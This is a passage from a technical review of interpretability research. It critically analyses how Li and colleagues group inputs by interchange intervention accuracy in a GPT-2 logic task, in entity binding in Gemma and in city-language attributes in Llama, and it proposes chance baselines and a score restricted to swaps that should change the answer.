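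Xia, Liu and Gu (2026), in *Maximum Edge-based Quasi-Clique*, explain that quasi-cliques are hard to search for because part of a quasi-clique need not be a quasi-clique itself. If 99 inputs are all linked to each other and a 100th has no links, the group has a density of 0.98, but the unlinked input and any nine others have a density of only 0.80. However, removing a member with no more than the average number of links never lowers the density. The largest quasi-clique can therefore always be built by adding inputs one at a time, in the right order, without falling below the threshold. A greedy search may not find that order. Finding the largest quasi-clique with certainty is NP-hard, but Xia and colleagues offer an exact algorithm that was up to four orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones in tests on 253 graphs. It might be fast enough to check the greedy results on graphs of a few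 hundred inputs.

### The logic task

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to judge sequences of six symbols, $t_0$ to $t_5$. The answer depends on three comparisons:

$$o_1 = (t_2 \neq t_4), \qquad o_2 = (t_0 \neq t_5), \qquad o_3 = (t_1 = t_3)$$

$$o_4 = o_1 \wedge o_2, \qquad o_5 = o_4 \vee o_3$$

For the sequence A,B,C,D,E,F, both $o_1$ and $o_2$ are true, so the answer $o_5$ is true even though B and D differ. Changing E to C makes $o_1$ false, and the answer becomes false. Each of the three comparisons is true about half the time.

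A prompt consists of five solved examples, then the sequence to judge, followed by "=". The paper's main text gives a dataset size of 20,000, while the appendix gives 2,048 training examples. The network reached 99.7% accuracy, and Li and colleagues removed the sequences it got wrong.

Training gave the network only prompts and answers, so it could have learned any formula that gives the right answers. One alternative is $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which agrees with $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ on every input.

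The starting hypothesis has $o_5$ as its only intermediate variable, which makes it the trivial model. Even the trivial model can fail here, because DAS can copy only one direction at one position, whereas the alignment in the addition task could copy 256 directions. Its IIA was almost perfect at the final position but about 0.78 at position 77, after layer 7. A swap with no effect would score $(5/8)^2 + (3/8)^2$, or 0.53, because the answer is true for five eighths of inputs. Li and colleagues chose position 77 for diagnosis because its score was imperfect but well above chance.

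### Where a score of 0.78 could come from

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the activations at position 77 can depend only on symbols up to that position. If every symbol and comma is one token, each solved example takes up 14 tokens: six symbols, five commas, "=", the answer and a separator. Counting from zero, the five examples fill positions 0 to 69, and the sequence to judge runs from position 70 to the "=" at position 81. Position 77 is then the comma after $t_3$. The network can compute $o_3$ there because $t_1$ and $t_3$ have already appeared, but it can't compute $o_1$, $o_2$ or $o_4$ because $t_4$ and $t_5$ come later.

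Suppose the copied direction carries $o_3$ and nothing else that matters, while $o_4$ reaches the answer by another route. After a swap with base $b$ and source $s$, the network and the trivial model give

$$\text{network: } o_4(b) \vee o_3(s), \qquad\qquad \text{model: } o_4(s) \vee o_3(s)$$

Li and colleagues do not calculate what IIA this would produce, but it is easy to do. $o_4$ is true for a quarter of inputs and $o_3$ for half, independently of each other. That gives four kinds of source:

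| $o_4$ and $o_3$ in the source | Share of sources | Model predicts | Network returns | Share of bases that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, false | 3/8 | False | $o_4$ of the base | 3/4 |
| False, true | 3/8 | True | True | 1 |
| True, false | 1/8 | True | $o_4$ of the base | 1/4 |
| True, true | 1/8 | True | True | 1 |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding up the rows gives

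$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{9}{32} + \frac{12}{32} + \frac{1}{32} + \frac{4}{32} = \frac{26}{32} \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the reported 0.78, and a slightly inaccurate direction would explain the difference. But a direction that carried only $o_1 \vee o_3$ would score 0.75, which is just as close, so the score alone doesn't identify $o_3$. The only reason to exclude $o_1 \vee o_3$ is that $o_1$ depends on $t_4$, which comes after position 77.

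### How the inputs divide

The same assumption determines which inputs are linked. If two inputs have the same value of $o_4$, the network and the model agree after a swap in either direction, whatever the values of $o_3$. If their values of $o_4$ differ, a swap succeeds only when $o_3$ is true in the source, so both swaps succeed only if $o_3$ is true for both inputs.

The inputs with $o_4$ false therefore form a clique containing three quarters of all inputs. No clique can be larger. If a clique included both inputs with $o_4$ true and inputs with $o_4$ false, every member would be linked to an input with the other value, so $o_3$ would have to be true for every member, which holds for only half of the inputs.

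The remaining quarter, with $o_4$ true, is also a clique. Every swap within either group succeeds, and half of the swaps between the groups do. Li and colleagues report this pattern at position 77, with high accuracy within both groups and low accuracy between them.

They describe the larger group as "dominated by" inputs with $o_4$ false in one place and as containing only such inputs in another. At a density of 0.98, one would expect a few exceptions. With 1,000 inputs, a group of the 750 that have $o_4$ false could include 15 others before its density fell below the threshold.

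The greedy search could also have missed this group. The best-connected inputs are those with $o_4$ false and $o_3$ true, which have links to seven eighths of all inputs, so all ten starting points are likely to be of this kind. If the first input of a different kind to join has both variables false, the group grows to the full three quarters, but if it has both true, the group grows to include the inputs with $o_3$ true and stops at about half. Both additions leave the density at 100%, and the published pseudocode takes whichever it reaches first. If it goes through the inputs in the same order every time, all ten searches will make the same choice, so the extra starting points won't reduce the risk of missing the group.

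### Rewriting the hypothesis

When $o_4$ is false, the answer is the same as $o_3$, so a direction that carries only $o_3$ can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. When $o_4$ is true, the answer is always true, which limits what agreement in the smaller group can show. Li and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis has merged two variables, and they rewrite it as $o_5 = o_4 \vee o_3$.

If this diagnosis is right, the trivial model failed at position 77 only because its variable was the wrong label for the direction. A model with $o_3$ as its intermediate variable should succeed with the same direction on every pair, including pairs from different groups, so its IIA should be close to 1. Li and colleagues later searched for every variable and found $o_3$ at position 77 after layer 7.

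Relabelling the direction also removes the need for groups. Under the assumption used here, the network processes every input in the same way, and the inputs fall into two groups only because the hypothesis is wrong. Clear groups in the addition task could have the same cause, so it is worth trying a better variable before concluding that the network has several algorithms.

Li and colleagues then look for $o_4$. They find a near-perfect alignment at position 81 after layer 7, where the network has read the whole sequence, and a weaker one at position 78 after layer 5. They apply the method to the weaker alignment. The inputs again form two groups with high accuracy within each, and $o_1$ is always false in the target group. They conclude that $o_4$ has $o_1$ and $o_2$ as its parts, which completes the hierarchy from the three comparisons to the answer.

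The second split is harder to explain by the same reasoning. By the count above, position 78 is the symbol $t_4$, where the network can compute $o_1$ but not $o_2$. Suppose the direction carries $o_1$ and nothing else relevant. A swap then fails only when $o_3$ is false in the base, $o_1$ is true in the source and the two inputs have different values of $o_2$. This happens in one case in eight, so the IIA should be 0.875. Even a swap with no effect would score 0.81, because the value of $o_4$ often makes no difference to the answer.

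Under this assumption, the inputs with $o_1$ false form a clique containing half of all inputs. But a quarter of the swaps among the other half fail, which is hard to reconcile with high accuracy in both groups. A larger clique, with five eighths of the inputs, contains all those with $o_2$ true and those with $o_1$ and $o_2$ false and $o_3$ true. We would therefore expect the inputs to divide mainly by $o_2$, the variable that the direction doesn't carry, just as they divided by $o_4$ in the first round. Perhaps the direction carries more than $o_1$, or perhaps the greedy search stopped at the smaller clique. The accuracies for these two groups would help decide between these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

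### Predicting the group of a new input

For the classifier, Li and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an input and assigns a group according to the total. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the features that remain should show what separates the groups. They train the classifier on 80% of the sampled inputs and test it on the rest. If it classifies the test inputs accurately, the groups probably follow some property of the inputs and are not an accident of the sample.

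They train two classifiers for each split. The first receives the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ as hand-labelled features. These are enough to reproduce the first split exactly, because the classifier can weight $o_1$ and $o_2$ equally, ignore $o_3$, and choose the smaller group only when both $o_1$ and $o_2$ are true.

The second classifier receives features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to represent an activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary. Nobody has to label the inputs beforehand. Li and colleagues used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists 24,576 for one of the layers and gives web text as the dataset. Because these SAEs were made for the original GPT-2 small, their features may describe the retrained network's activations less well.

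According to Li and colleagues, both classifiers generalise to new inputs and mostly agree with each other. But they give no accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how the classifiers compare with always choosing the larger group, which would be right about 75% of the time in the first round.

The success of the SAE classifier in that round is also puzzling. Li and colleagues say they took its features from the aligned position, which was 77. The groups depend on $o_4$, which depends on $t_4$ and $t_5$, and the network has not yet read those symbols at position 77. Unless the earlier symbols in the dataset happen to predict the later ones, no classifier could do better than 75% from those activations. Features from position 81 would make a fairer test. The problem does not arise in the second round, because the network can already compare $t_2$ and $t_4$ at position 78.

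### Which of the two formulas the network uses

Li and colleagues claim that these results show the network using $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ and not the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. The first round can't support this, because both formulas need $o_3$. A network that used the second formula could compute $o_3$ at position 77 and feed it into both brackets. Copying $o_3$ from a source would then give

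$$\big(o_1(b) \vee o_3(s)\big) \wedge \big(o_2(b) \vee o_3(s)\big) = o_4(b) \vee o_3(s)$$

which is the same output as before. The IIA, the links and the groups would all be identical.

The near-perfect alignment for $o_4$ at position 81 is better evidence. It counts against a version of the second formula in which the network has already computed the two brackets by layer 7 and its answer depends on nothing else. When both brackets are true, it is impossible to tell from them whether $o_3$ is true or $o_1$ and $o_2$ both are. In that network, no way of combining the brackets from base and source could match the $o_4$ model on more than 81% of random pairs. The near-perfect score doesn't exclude a network that still holds the three comparisons separately after layer 7 and combines them later, although it would be harder to imitate $o_4$ in such a network by copying one direction.

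The obvious check is to search for alignments for the bracketed terms, $o_1 \vee o_3$ and $o_2 \vee o_3$. Li and colleagues report alignment searches for $o_1$ to $o_5$, but not for these two. If the answer depended only on $o_3$ and $o_4$ after layer 7, an alignment for either term could succeed on at most 83% of random pairs. A score well above 83% would be evidence against the formula Li and colleagues favour.

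Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, on a similar task where $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$ and $B \wedge (A \vee C)$ always give the same answer. They trained one small network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then looked for the variables of both formulas in each network, using several kinds of alignment, including linear ones like those of DAS. With linear alignments, in the layer trained to hold the variables, the formula each network was trained to use had an IIA of almost 1. The other formula reached about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. This difference almost disappeared with non-linear alignments.

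Linear alignments can thus distinguish two equivalent formulas, at least in networks trained to follow one of them. The network of Li and colleagues was not trained this way, so both formulas might pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two algorithms for this task and found perfect alignments for both, 159 in total. Rejecting the other formula therefore requires testing its variables too, even if $o_4$ scores well.

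### What a person still has to do

The search returns lists of inputs, and the classifier returns weights. Someone still has to notice that $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false for every input in one list, decide that the network might compute this variable, and write a mechanism for it before DAS can test it.

The hand-labelled classifier makes this step easier, but it can only assign the labels it is given. In the logic task, those labels were the three comparisons that Li and colleagues had used to define the correct answer. They describe the result as recovering a hypothesis from scratch, and the starting hypothesis did contain only the answer, but they supplied the comparisons used to describe the groups. They acknowledge that the method depends on how the researcher frames the task, and compare it to a structured search through programs.

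SAE features don't depend on labels in this way, but a person has to interpret them, and a feature that predicts the group need not be a variable in the algorithm. In the logic task, a program could make the choice, because three true-or-false labels allow only 256 true-or-false functions. It could compare each function with the groups and test the best matches by intervention. Questions about a city or a character in a story don't come with such a list of candidates.

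## Groups found in pretrained language models

Li and colleagues trained the logic network themselves and knew which function it had to compute. They also applied their method to two models already trained on ordinary text, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's task was to track who did what in a list of sentences, and Llama's was to name the language people speak in a city. Other researchers had already worked out where the starting hypothesis fails for the first task, so the groups can be compared with those findings.

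### Three ways to look up an answer

After reading "John fills a cup with beer" and nine similar sentences, a model can say who filled a cup only if it has some record that John and the cup belong together. Researchers call this entity binding. Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, suggested that models find the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared this hypothesis with two alternatives:

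- In the positional mechanism, the network works out which sentence the question is about, such as the second, and returns the answer from the sentence in that place.
- In the lexical mechanism, it keeps the entity that the question names and returns whatever shares a sentence with it.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it keeps a pointer to the answer itself and follows the pointer back to where the answer appears in the text.

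Each mechanism is a causal model with one intermediate variable. On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which an interchange intervention separates them. This is their example:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Sentence 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Sentence 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
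| Sentence 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The intervention copies the entire residual stream vector at the last token from the source into the base, at the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. If the vector carries the position, the network outputs "jam", from the second sentence of the base. If it carries the name "Ann", the output is "ale", which Ann loves in the base. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the output is "pie", from the third sentence. If the swap has no effect, the output remains "tea".

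A model that processes text from left to right sometimes needs the reflexive mechanism. To answer "Who loves tea?" lexically, the network would need to store "tea" at the word "Tim", but it processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea.

In the example, a pointer to "pie" and the finished answer "pie" would give the same output. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the base. If the vector held the finished answer, the network would still output "cod". It didn't do so until they copied the vector one layer later. Before that layer, then, the vector holds a pointer, which works only if the base contains the word it points to.

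### Position works best at the ends of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They tested two of the models, including the one Li and colleagues later used, on eight more tasks, with subjects such as laboratory experiments and sports.

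With 20 sentences in the list, the network nearly always gives the answer that the positional mechanism predicts when the source's question is about one of the first or last sentences. For sentences in the middle, that mechanism accounts for only about 20% of answers. Many of the rest match the lexical or reflexive prediction. Answers that match none of the three predictions tend to come from sentences close to the position that the positional mechanism predicts, so the network seems to represent positions in the middle of the list only approximately.

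The other two mechanisms make up for this. The network relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its sentence, as in "Who loves tea?", and mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last. It uses both when the answer is in between.

The same experiment with 3 to 20 sentences shows why earlier studies found position sufficient. In a list of three, nearly every sentence is at the start or end. As the list grows, position becomes less reliable in the middle, even when filler text keeps the total length constant, so the number of entities matters more than prompt length.

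### A model that adds the three signals

Pîslar and colleagues combined causal models by switching off the variables that a group of inputs does not use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues build on that idea but leave all three variables on for every input. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the sentences to which the positional, lexical and reflexive variables point. The score of the candidate answer in sentence $i$ is

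$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of nearby sentences. Its width $\sigma$ is a quadratic function of the position, so the curve can widen in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single sentence by a weight that depends on that sentence's position. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

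Adding scores this way lets weak signals combine to produce a confident answer. Suppose there are 20 candidates and two signals that each add 3 to the score of one candidate. If the signals point to different candidates, each of those two gets a probability of about 35%, but if they point to the same candidate, it gets more than 95%. Similarly, when Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged the swap in Gemma so that position agreed with the reflexive or the lexical signal, the network consistently chose the entity that both indicated.

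To fit the weights, they ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ (1.2 million in total) and averaged the network's output probabilities for each combination. They fitted the model on 70% of these averages. The table shows how similar the model's predictions are to the network's averages on the test set, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). These results are for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on the task about musicians.

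| Model | Answer first in its sentence | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, all on one sentence | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every sentence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

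The purely positional model does worse than one that gives every sentence the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one sentence and scores badly whenever the network gives a neighbouring sentence a higher probability. If the network gives the predicted sentence a probability of 20%, as it does in the middle of the list, the similarity is only 0.39.

The fit is also close for another task and for a Qwen model, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.95. But longer texts change the balance between the mechanisms. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the sentences, the lexical signal is weaker, and the positional signal almost disappears in the first half of the list, except for the first sentence.

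### Sorting the prompts automatically

Li and colleagues gave Gemma ten sentences about people filling containers with liquids and asked it questions about them. It answered over 98% of the questions correctly, and they kept only the ones it got right. Their high-level model has one variable, the position of the sentence the question is about. They copied the whole vector at the final position after layer 15 instead of searching for a subspace, and built the interchange graph from 512 prompts.

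Only 24% of pairs have a link. The greedy search found a large group made up mostly of prompts about sentences near the two ends of the list (0, 1, 2 and 9, counting from zero) and left out most prompts about the middle sentences (3 to 8). The search therefore recovered the U shape without a plot of accuracy against position.

Two trained classifiers predict the group of a new prompt. The first receives the position of the sentence the prompt is about, and learns to put prompts about sentences 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the group. The prompts it selects have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% and a density of 81%. The search that found the original group required a density of 98%, so that group can't have contained every prompt about those four sentences. The second classifier receives sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and reaches an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%.

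The second classifier's advantage suggests that something beyond position determines how well the positional hypothesis works. Perhaps the network encodes "third sentence" more sharply in some prompts than in others, and SAE features reflect this. But a classifier can also raise both figures by selecting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison needs groups of the same size. A classifier trained on the raw activations would also be a useful comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables of a causal model.

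A prompt's position affects the result mainly when the prompt is the source. The copied vector contains the network's representation of the source's question, and the base supplies only the list in which to look up the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that the position the base asks about makes little difference. Suppose, then, that a swap succeeds 90% of the time if the source asks about an end of the list and 20% of the time if it asks about the middle, whatever the base. If all ten positions are equally common, this gives:

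| Pair | Share of pairs | IIA | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about the ends | 16% | 90% | 81% |
| One about an end, one about the middle | 48% | 55% | 18% |
| Both about the middle | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| All pairs | 100% | 48% | 23% |

The 90% comes from the position classifier. The 20% comes from lists of 20 sentences, so it is only a rough guide for lists of ten. Even so, the calculation gives almost exactly the densities that Li and colleagues report, 81% among the prompts about the ends and 24% overall.

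If this is right, a prompt about the middle of the list works well as a base. When it receives a vector from a prompt about the first sentence, the network looks up the first name in the list, as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap usually fails, so the prompt about the middle of the list ends up outside the group. Separate results for the two directions would confirm this.

### One mechanism per input, or several at once

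The two studies describe the same behaviour differently. Li and colleagues sort prompts into those that the positional hypothesis explains and those it doesn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that all three mechanisms act on every prompt, with weights that vary by position. The two accounts differ mainly in the middle of the list, because position almost entirely determines the answer near the ends.

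The similarity of 0.95 is consistent with both, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their model to averages. Suppose that over 150 swaps the network gives an average probability of 60% to the reflexive answer and 40% to the positional one. Each swap might produce that 60/40 split, or the network might be certain of the reflexive answer in 90 swaps and of the positional answer in the other 60. The average is the same, but the second case would suit a division into groups. Checking the 150 results individually would show which case holds.

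Sorting would also be the better description if a source that follows the positional hypothesis with one base also followed it with others. The entity lists that Li and colleagues used give some reason to doubt this. Each prompt uses ten names from a pool of 20, so if the names are drawn separately for each prompt, the source's answer appears in the base only about half the time. Suppose the source's question is about the sixth sentence and the answer is Kate. If the base doesn't mention Kate, the pointer to her has no target and the network has to rely on position. If Kate is in the second sentence of another base, the pointer competes with position and the network may well answer "Kate". The same source could then follow the positional hypothesis with one base but not with another, and no assignment of single prompts to groups would capture that.

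The best existing evidence that several mechanisms operate in one prompt comes from removing the entities that the lexical or reflexive mechanism points to. The model's answers then cluster around the position copied from the source. If some prompts used only the reflexive mechanism, their vectors would contain no usable position, and removing the target should produce answers unrelated to the copied position. The positional signal must therefore be present, at least weakly, in many prompts where another mechanism normally determines the answer.

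A more direct test would measure each signal inside a single run. Attention computes a score for every earlier token, which determines how much weight that token gets. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits these scores into contributions from separate features and a remainder that the features don't explain. It applies this method to binding in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. The results would favour a mixture if position and the lexical signal both added substantially to the same token's score in the same prompt, and sorting if only one did in each prompt and which one varied between prompts.

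Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, label each swap with the one mechanism whose answer the network gives, and report the share of each. These shares are enough to compare networks, though each label records only which signal prevailed. They tested 22 models. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors used in attention by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. In the 13 models that use RoPE the same way in every layer, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the positional mechanism had the largest share. In the other nine, which vary the encoding from layer to layer, the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Among swaps that fit one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

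They also compared small models that differ only in these design choices. Using RoPE only in the layers that attend to nearby text, and no position encoding in the rest, roughly halved the ratio of positional to other answers. The group that Li and colleagues found in Gemma 2 may therefore be much smaller in newer models of this kind.

### Separating a city's language from its country

For the second case, Li and colleagues used a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAVEL* to test whether interpretability methods can isolate one fact about an entity from others. It covers 3,552 cities, with six attributes for each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A good alignment for language has to change the language and leave the other five alone. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the outputs should be:

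| Prompt about Paris | Without a swap | After copying only the language | After copying everything about the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Paris speak | French | Japanese | Japanese |
| Paris is in the country of | France | France | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe | Asia |

Ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only on prompts like the first, so it is free to find directions that change the country as well. Huang and colleagues added the other prompts to the training, and call the result multi-task DAS, or MDAS. For language, the loss is

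$$\text{Loss} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{language after the swap},\ \text{source's language}\big) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a}\mathrm{CE}\big(a \text{ after the swap},\ \text{base's } a\big)$$

where $a$ runs over the other five attributes and CE is cross-entropy, as before. The first term rewards a change and the second penalises side effects.

The main score averages the success rates on these two requirements. For cities and other entities that were not in the training data, MDAS scored 60.1% on Llama2-7B, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DAS and 40.5% for copying the whole vector. However, a subspace with no effect on the output would score at least 50%, because it would never disturb the other attributes. MDAS was therefore the best method tested, but it fell well short of isolating the attributes. Language was separable from continent but not from country. Changing either language or country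 tended to change the other, which makes sense if the model uses the country to work out the language.

### The English and Spanish groups

Li and colleagues used MDAS to look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that encodes a city's language, at the last token of the city's name. They tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and chose layer 14. During training they sampled questions about language five times as often as questions about the other attributes, to make sure swapping values in the subspace would change the language. The swap still rarely changed the language correctly, with an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data.

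The interchange graph was also sparse, with about 10% of pairs linked. The greedy search still found two dense groups, one almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. All other cities went into a third group with very low IIA. When Li and colleagues allowed fewer groups, the English-speaking cities separated first.

The overall density limits how large the two groups can be. If they contain shares $e$ and $s$ of the cities, links within them account for about $e^2 + s^2$ of all pairs, which can't exceed 10%. The two groups together therefore hold at most about 45% of the cities, and the alignment hardly works for the remaining majority.

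Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the language attribute only by collapsing it. They think the subspace still separates a few major languages but has lost the detail needed to change one language into another. The loss encourages this result when country and language share the same directions, because any swap that changes the language then also changes the country, and the second part of the loss penalises that. Training can reduce the penalty by finding directions that have little effect when swapped.

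The groups are weaker evidence that the subspace separates even English from Spanish. If copying the subspace's activations from a prompt about Madrid into one about London made Llama answer "Spanish", and the reverse swap gave "English", the two cities would be linked. With enough such links, the two groups would have merged. They stayed apart, so many swaps between them must fail in at least one direction. The high IIA within each group adds little evidence, because base and source share a language there and the swap is expected to leave the answer unchanged.

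Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAE features, and it assigned 90% of new inputs to the right group. Always choosing the third group would be right at least 55% of the time, so the features contain information about language. But the features come from the whole vector at layer 14, so they can't show what the MDAS subspace holds. Llama had answered all these prompts correctly, so it must represent the language somewhere. The individual features were hard to interpret, and Li and colleagues recognised the pattern much more easily by reading the lists of cities.

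A different search method might also produce different groups. *HyperDAS* (2025) reports better results than MDAS on this benchmark, including at layer 15 of the closely related Llama3-8B, but its method uses more than twice the compute for a single attribute. A simpler way to investigate the collapse is to run ordinary DAS at the same layer, without the penalty for changing other attributes. If the IIA for language rose sharply, the penalty probably caused the failure. If it stayed near 14%, layer 14 at the city's last token may be the wrong place to look, or the alignment may fit only the cities it was trained on.

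## When agreement inside a group is evidence

Li and colleagues report an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 98% within the group of English-speaking cities, and 90% among the entity-list prompts that their position classifier selects. The 98% is much weaker evidence for its hypothesis than the 90% is for its own. Swapping activations between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so activations that have no influence on the answer would also pass this test.

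### Swaps that should change nothing

A site in the network is inert if copying activations into it never affects the output. An inert site agrees with the high-level model on exactly the pairs where the model predicts no change. If the model predicts a change for a share $c$ of the pairs in a group, an inert site has an IIA of $1-c$ there. When the aligned variable has the same value throughout the group, $c$ is zero and the inert site scores 100%.

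The table applies this to the groups Li and colleagues found, treating the English group as purely English and the four list positions as equally common.

| Group | Pairs with a predicted change | IIA of an inert site | IIA reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking cities | 0% | 100% | About 98% |
| Logic inputs with $o_4$ true | 0% | 100% | High |
| Logic inputs with $o_4$ false | 50% | 50% | High |
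| Entity lists, positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 | 75% | 25% | 90% |

In the first round of the logic task, the variable is the answer $o_5$. It is always true when $o_4$ is true, but when $o_4$ is false it varies, and half of the swaps should change it. So only the good score in the larger group, where $o_4$ is false, is much evidence about the copied direction.

The positional groups do best by this criterion. A swap between a prompt about the first sentence and one about the last should make Gemma name a different person. Even if every swap between prompts about the same position succeeded, the swaps with a predicted change must have succeeded at least (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75 = 87% of the time.

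For the cities, an inert subspace would reproduce nearly everything in the graph. Two cities would be linked whenever they shared a language, so each language would form its own clique. A greedy search would take the largest languages first and leave the rest in a group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues found this pattern, with English splitting off before Spanish. Links within these two groups alone could also account for nearly all of the 10% of pairs that are linked. The IIA of 14.3% on held-out data is slightly higher, but its significance depends on how many of the test pairs shared a language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace still separates a few major languages, but nothing in the graph favours that explanation over an inert subspace.

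The same reasoning rules out an inert direction in the logic task. Such a direction would sort the inputs by their answer, with five eighths in one group and three eighths in the other. The groups that Li and colleagues found follow $o_4$ instead, and the larger one contains inputs with both answers. In the addition task, the XY model predicts a change for 93% of pairs, and an inert site would disagree with it on all of them. The largest clique from such a site would have 100 inputs, those with $X+Y=11$, so a group of several hundred can't come from swaps that have no effect.

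One remedy is to count only the pairs with a predicted change:

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{change}}(G) = \frac{\text{pairs in } G \text{ with a predicted change on which network and model agree}}{\text{pairs in } G \text{ with a predicted change}}$$

The score is this report's own proposal, and neither Li and colleagues nor Pîslar and colleagues report one like it. It extends the rule in the 2021 study of BERT that a clique must contain at least one link with a changed answer. For a purely English group, the formula is undefined (zero divided by zero), as it should be, because swaps inside that group can't test the hypothesis.

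The pairs with no predicted change should still be scored separately. On a task with two possible answers, a site where any disturbance flips the output would get every predicted change right but fail every pair where the answer should stay the same.

### How large a group chance would produce

The search finds a group using the same intervention results that determine its score. A clique has an IIA of 100% because the search looked for sets without failures. This agreement is evidence of a shared causal model only if a set this large would be unlikely to appear without one.

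Suppose each pair among 1,000 inputs has a link with probability one half, independently of the others. The expected number of cliques with $k$ members is

$$\binom{1000}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

since there are $\binom{1000}{k}$ ways to choose the members and all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs must have a link. For 15 members this comes to about 17, and for 16 members to about 0.03. The largest clique will almost always have 15 members. So a perfect group of 15 is no evidence of anything, although the hypothesis never fails inside it.

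Relaxing the requirement allows larger groups. The largest group in this random graph has about 16 members at a density of 0.98, the threshold that Li and colleagues use, and about 42 at 0.8. Searching across many layers and hypotheses adds little by comparison. The largest clique in a hundred such graphs would probably have 16 members.

Li and colleagues don't report a chance baseline for their entity lists, but the same calculation provides one. With 512 prompts and 24% of pairs linked at random, the largest clique would have seven or eight members. Prompts about the four favoured positions make up roughly 40% of the total, or about 200, so chance links cannot explain a group that contains most of them. Chance cannot explain the result from Pîslar and colleagues either. With random links at 50% density and a threshold of 1, six candidate models could together cover at most about 90 of the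 1,000 addition problems.

This baseline rules out a graph in which failures are unrelated to the inputs, but few wrong explanations produce such a graph. An inert direction in the logic task gives a clique containing five eighths of all inputs, far larger than any clique in a random graph, because whether a swap succeeds depends on the answer. In some graphs, almost any swap may succeed for certain inputs while most swaps fail for others. Inputs of the first kind will form a large group even if the hypothesis describes them no better than the rest.

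A tougher comparison would use graphs from known failures. An experimenter could run the same search on a random subspace of the same size, an inert site or a hypothesis already known to be false, and see how large its best group is. A candidate explanation should at least produce a larger group than a random graph does, but producing a larger group than these failures would be more informative.

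### When few inputs make the wrong variable look right

A hypothesis that passes on a set of inputs also passes on every subset, but one that fails may pass once we remove the inputs that made it fail. Dividing the inputs therefore lets more hypotheses pass, even when the groups are large and the swaps should change the answer.

For example, suppose a network copies its first input $x_1$ into a unit $u$ and its second input $x_2$ into a unit $v$, then outputs the value of $u$. The second input has no effect on the output. Suppose, though, that only the input pairs (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur.

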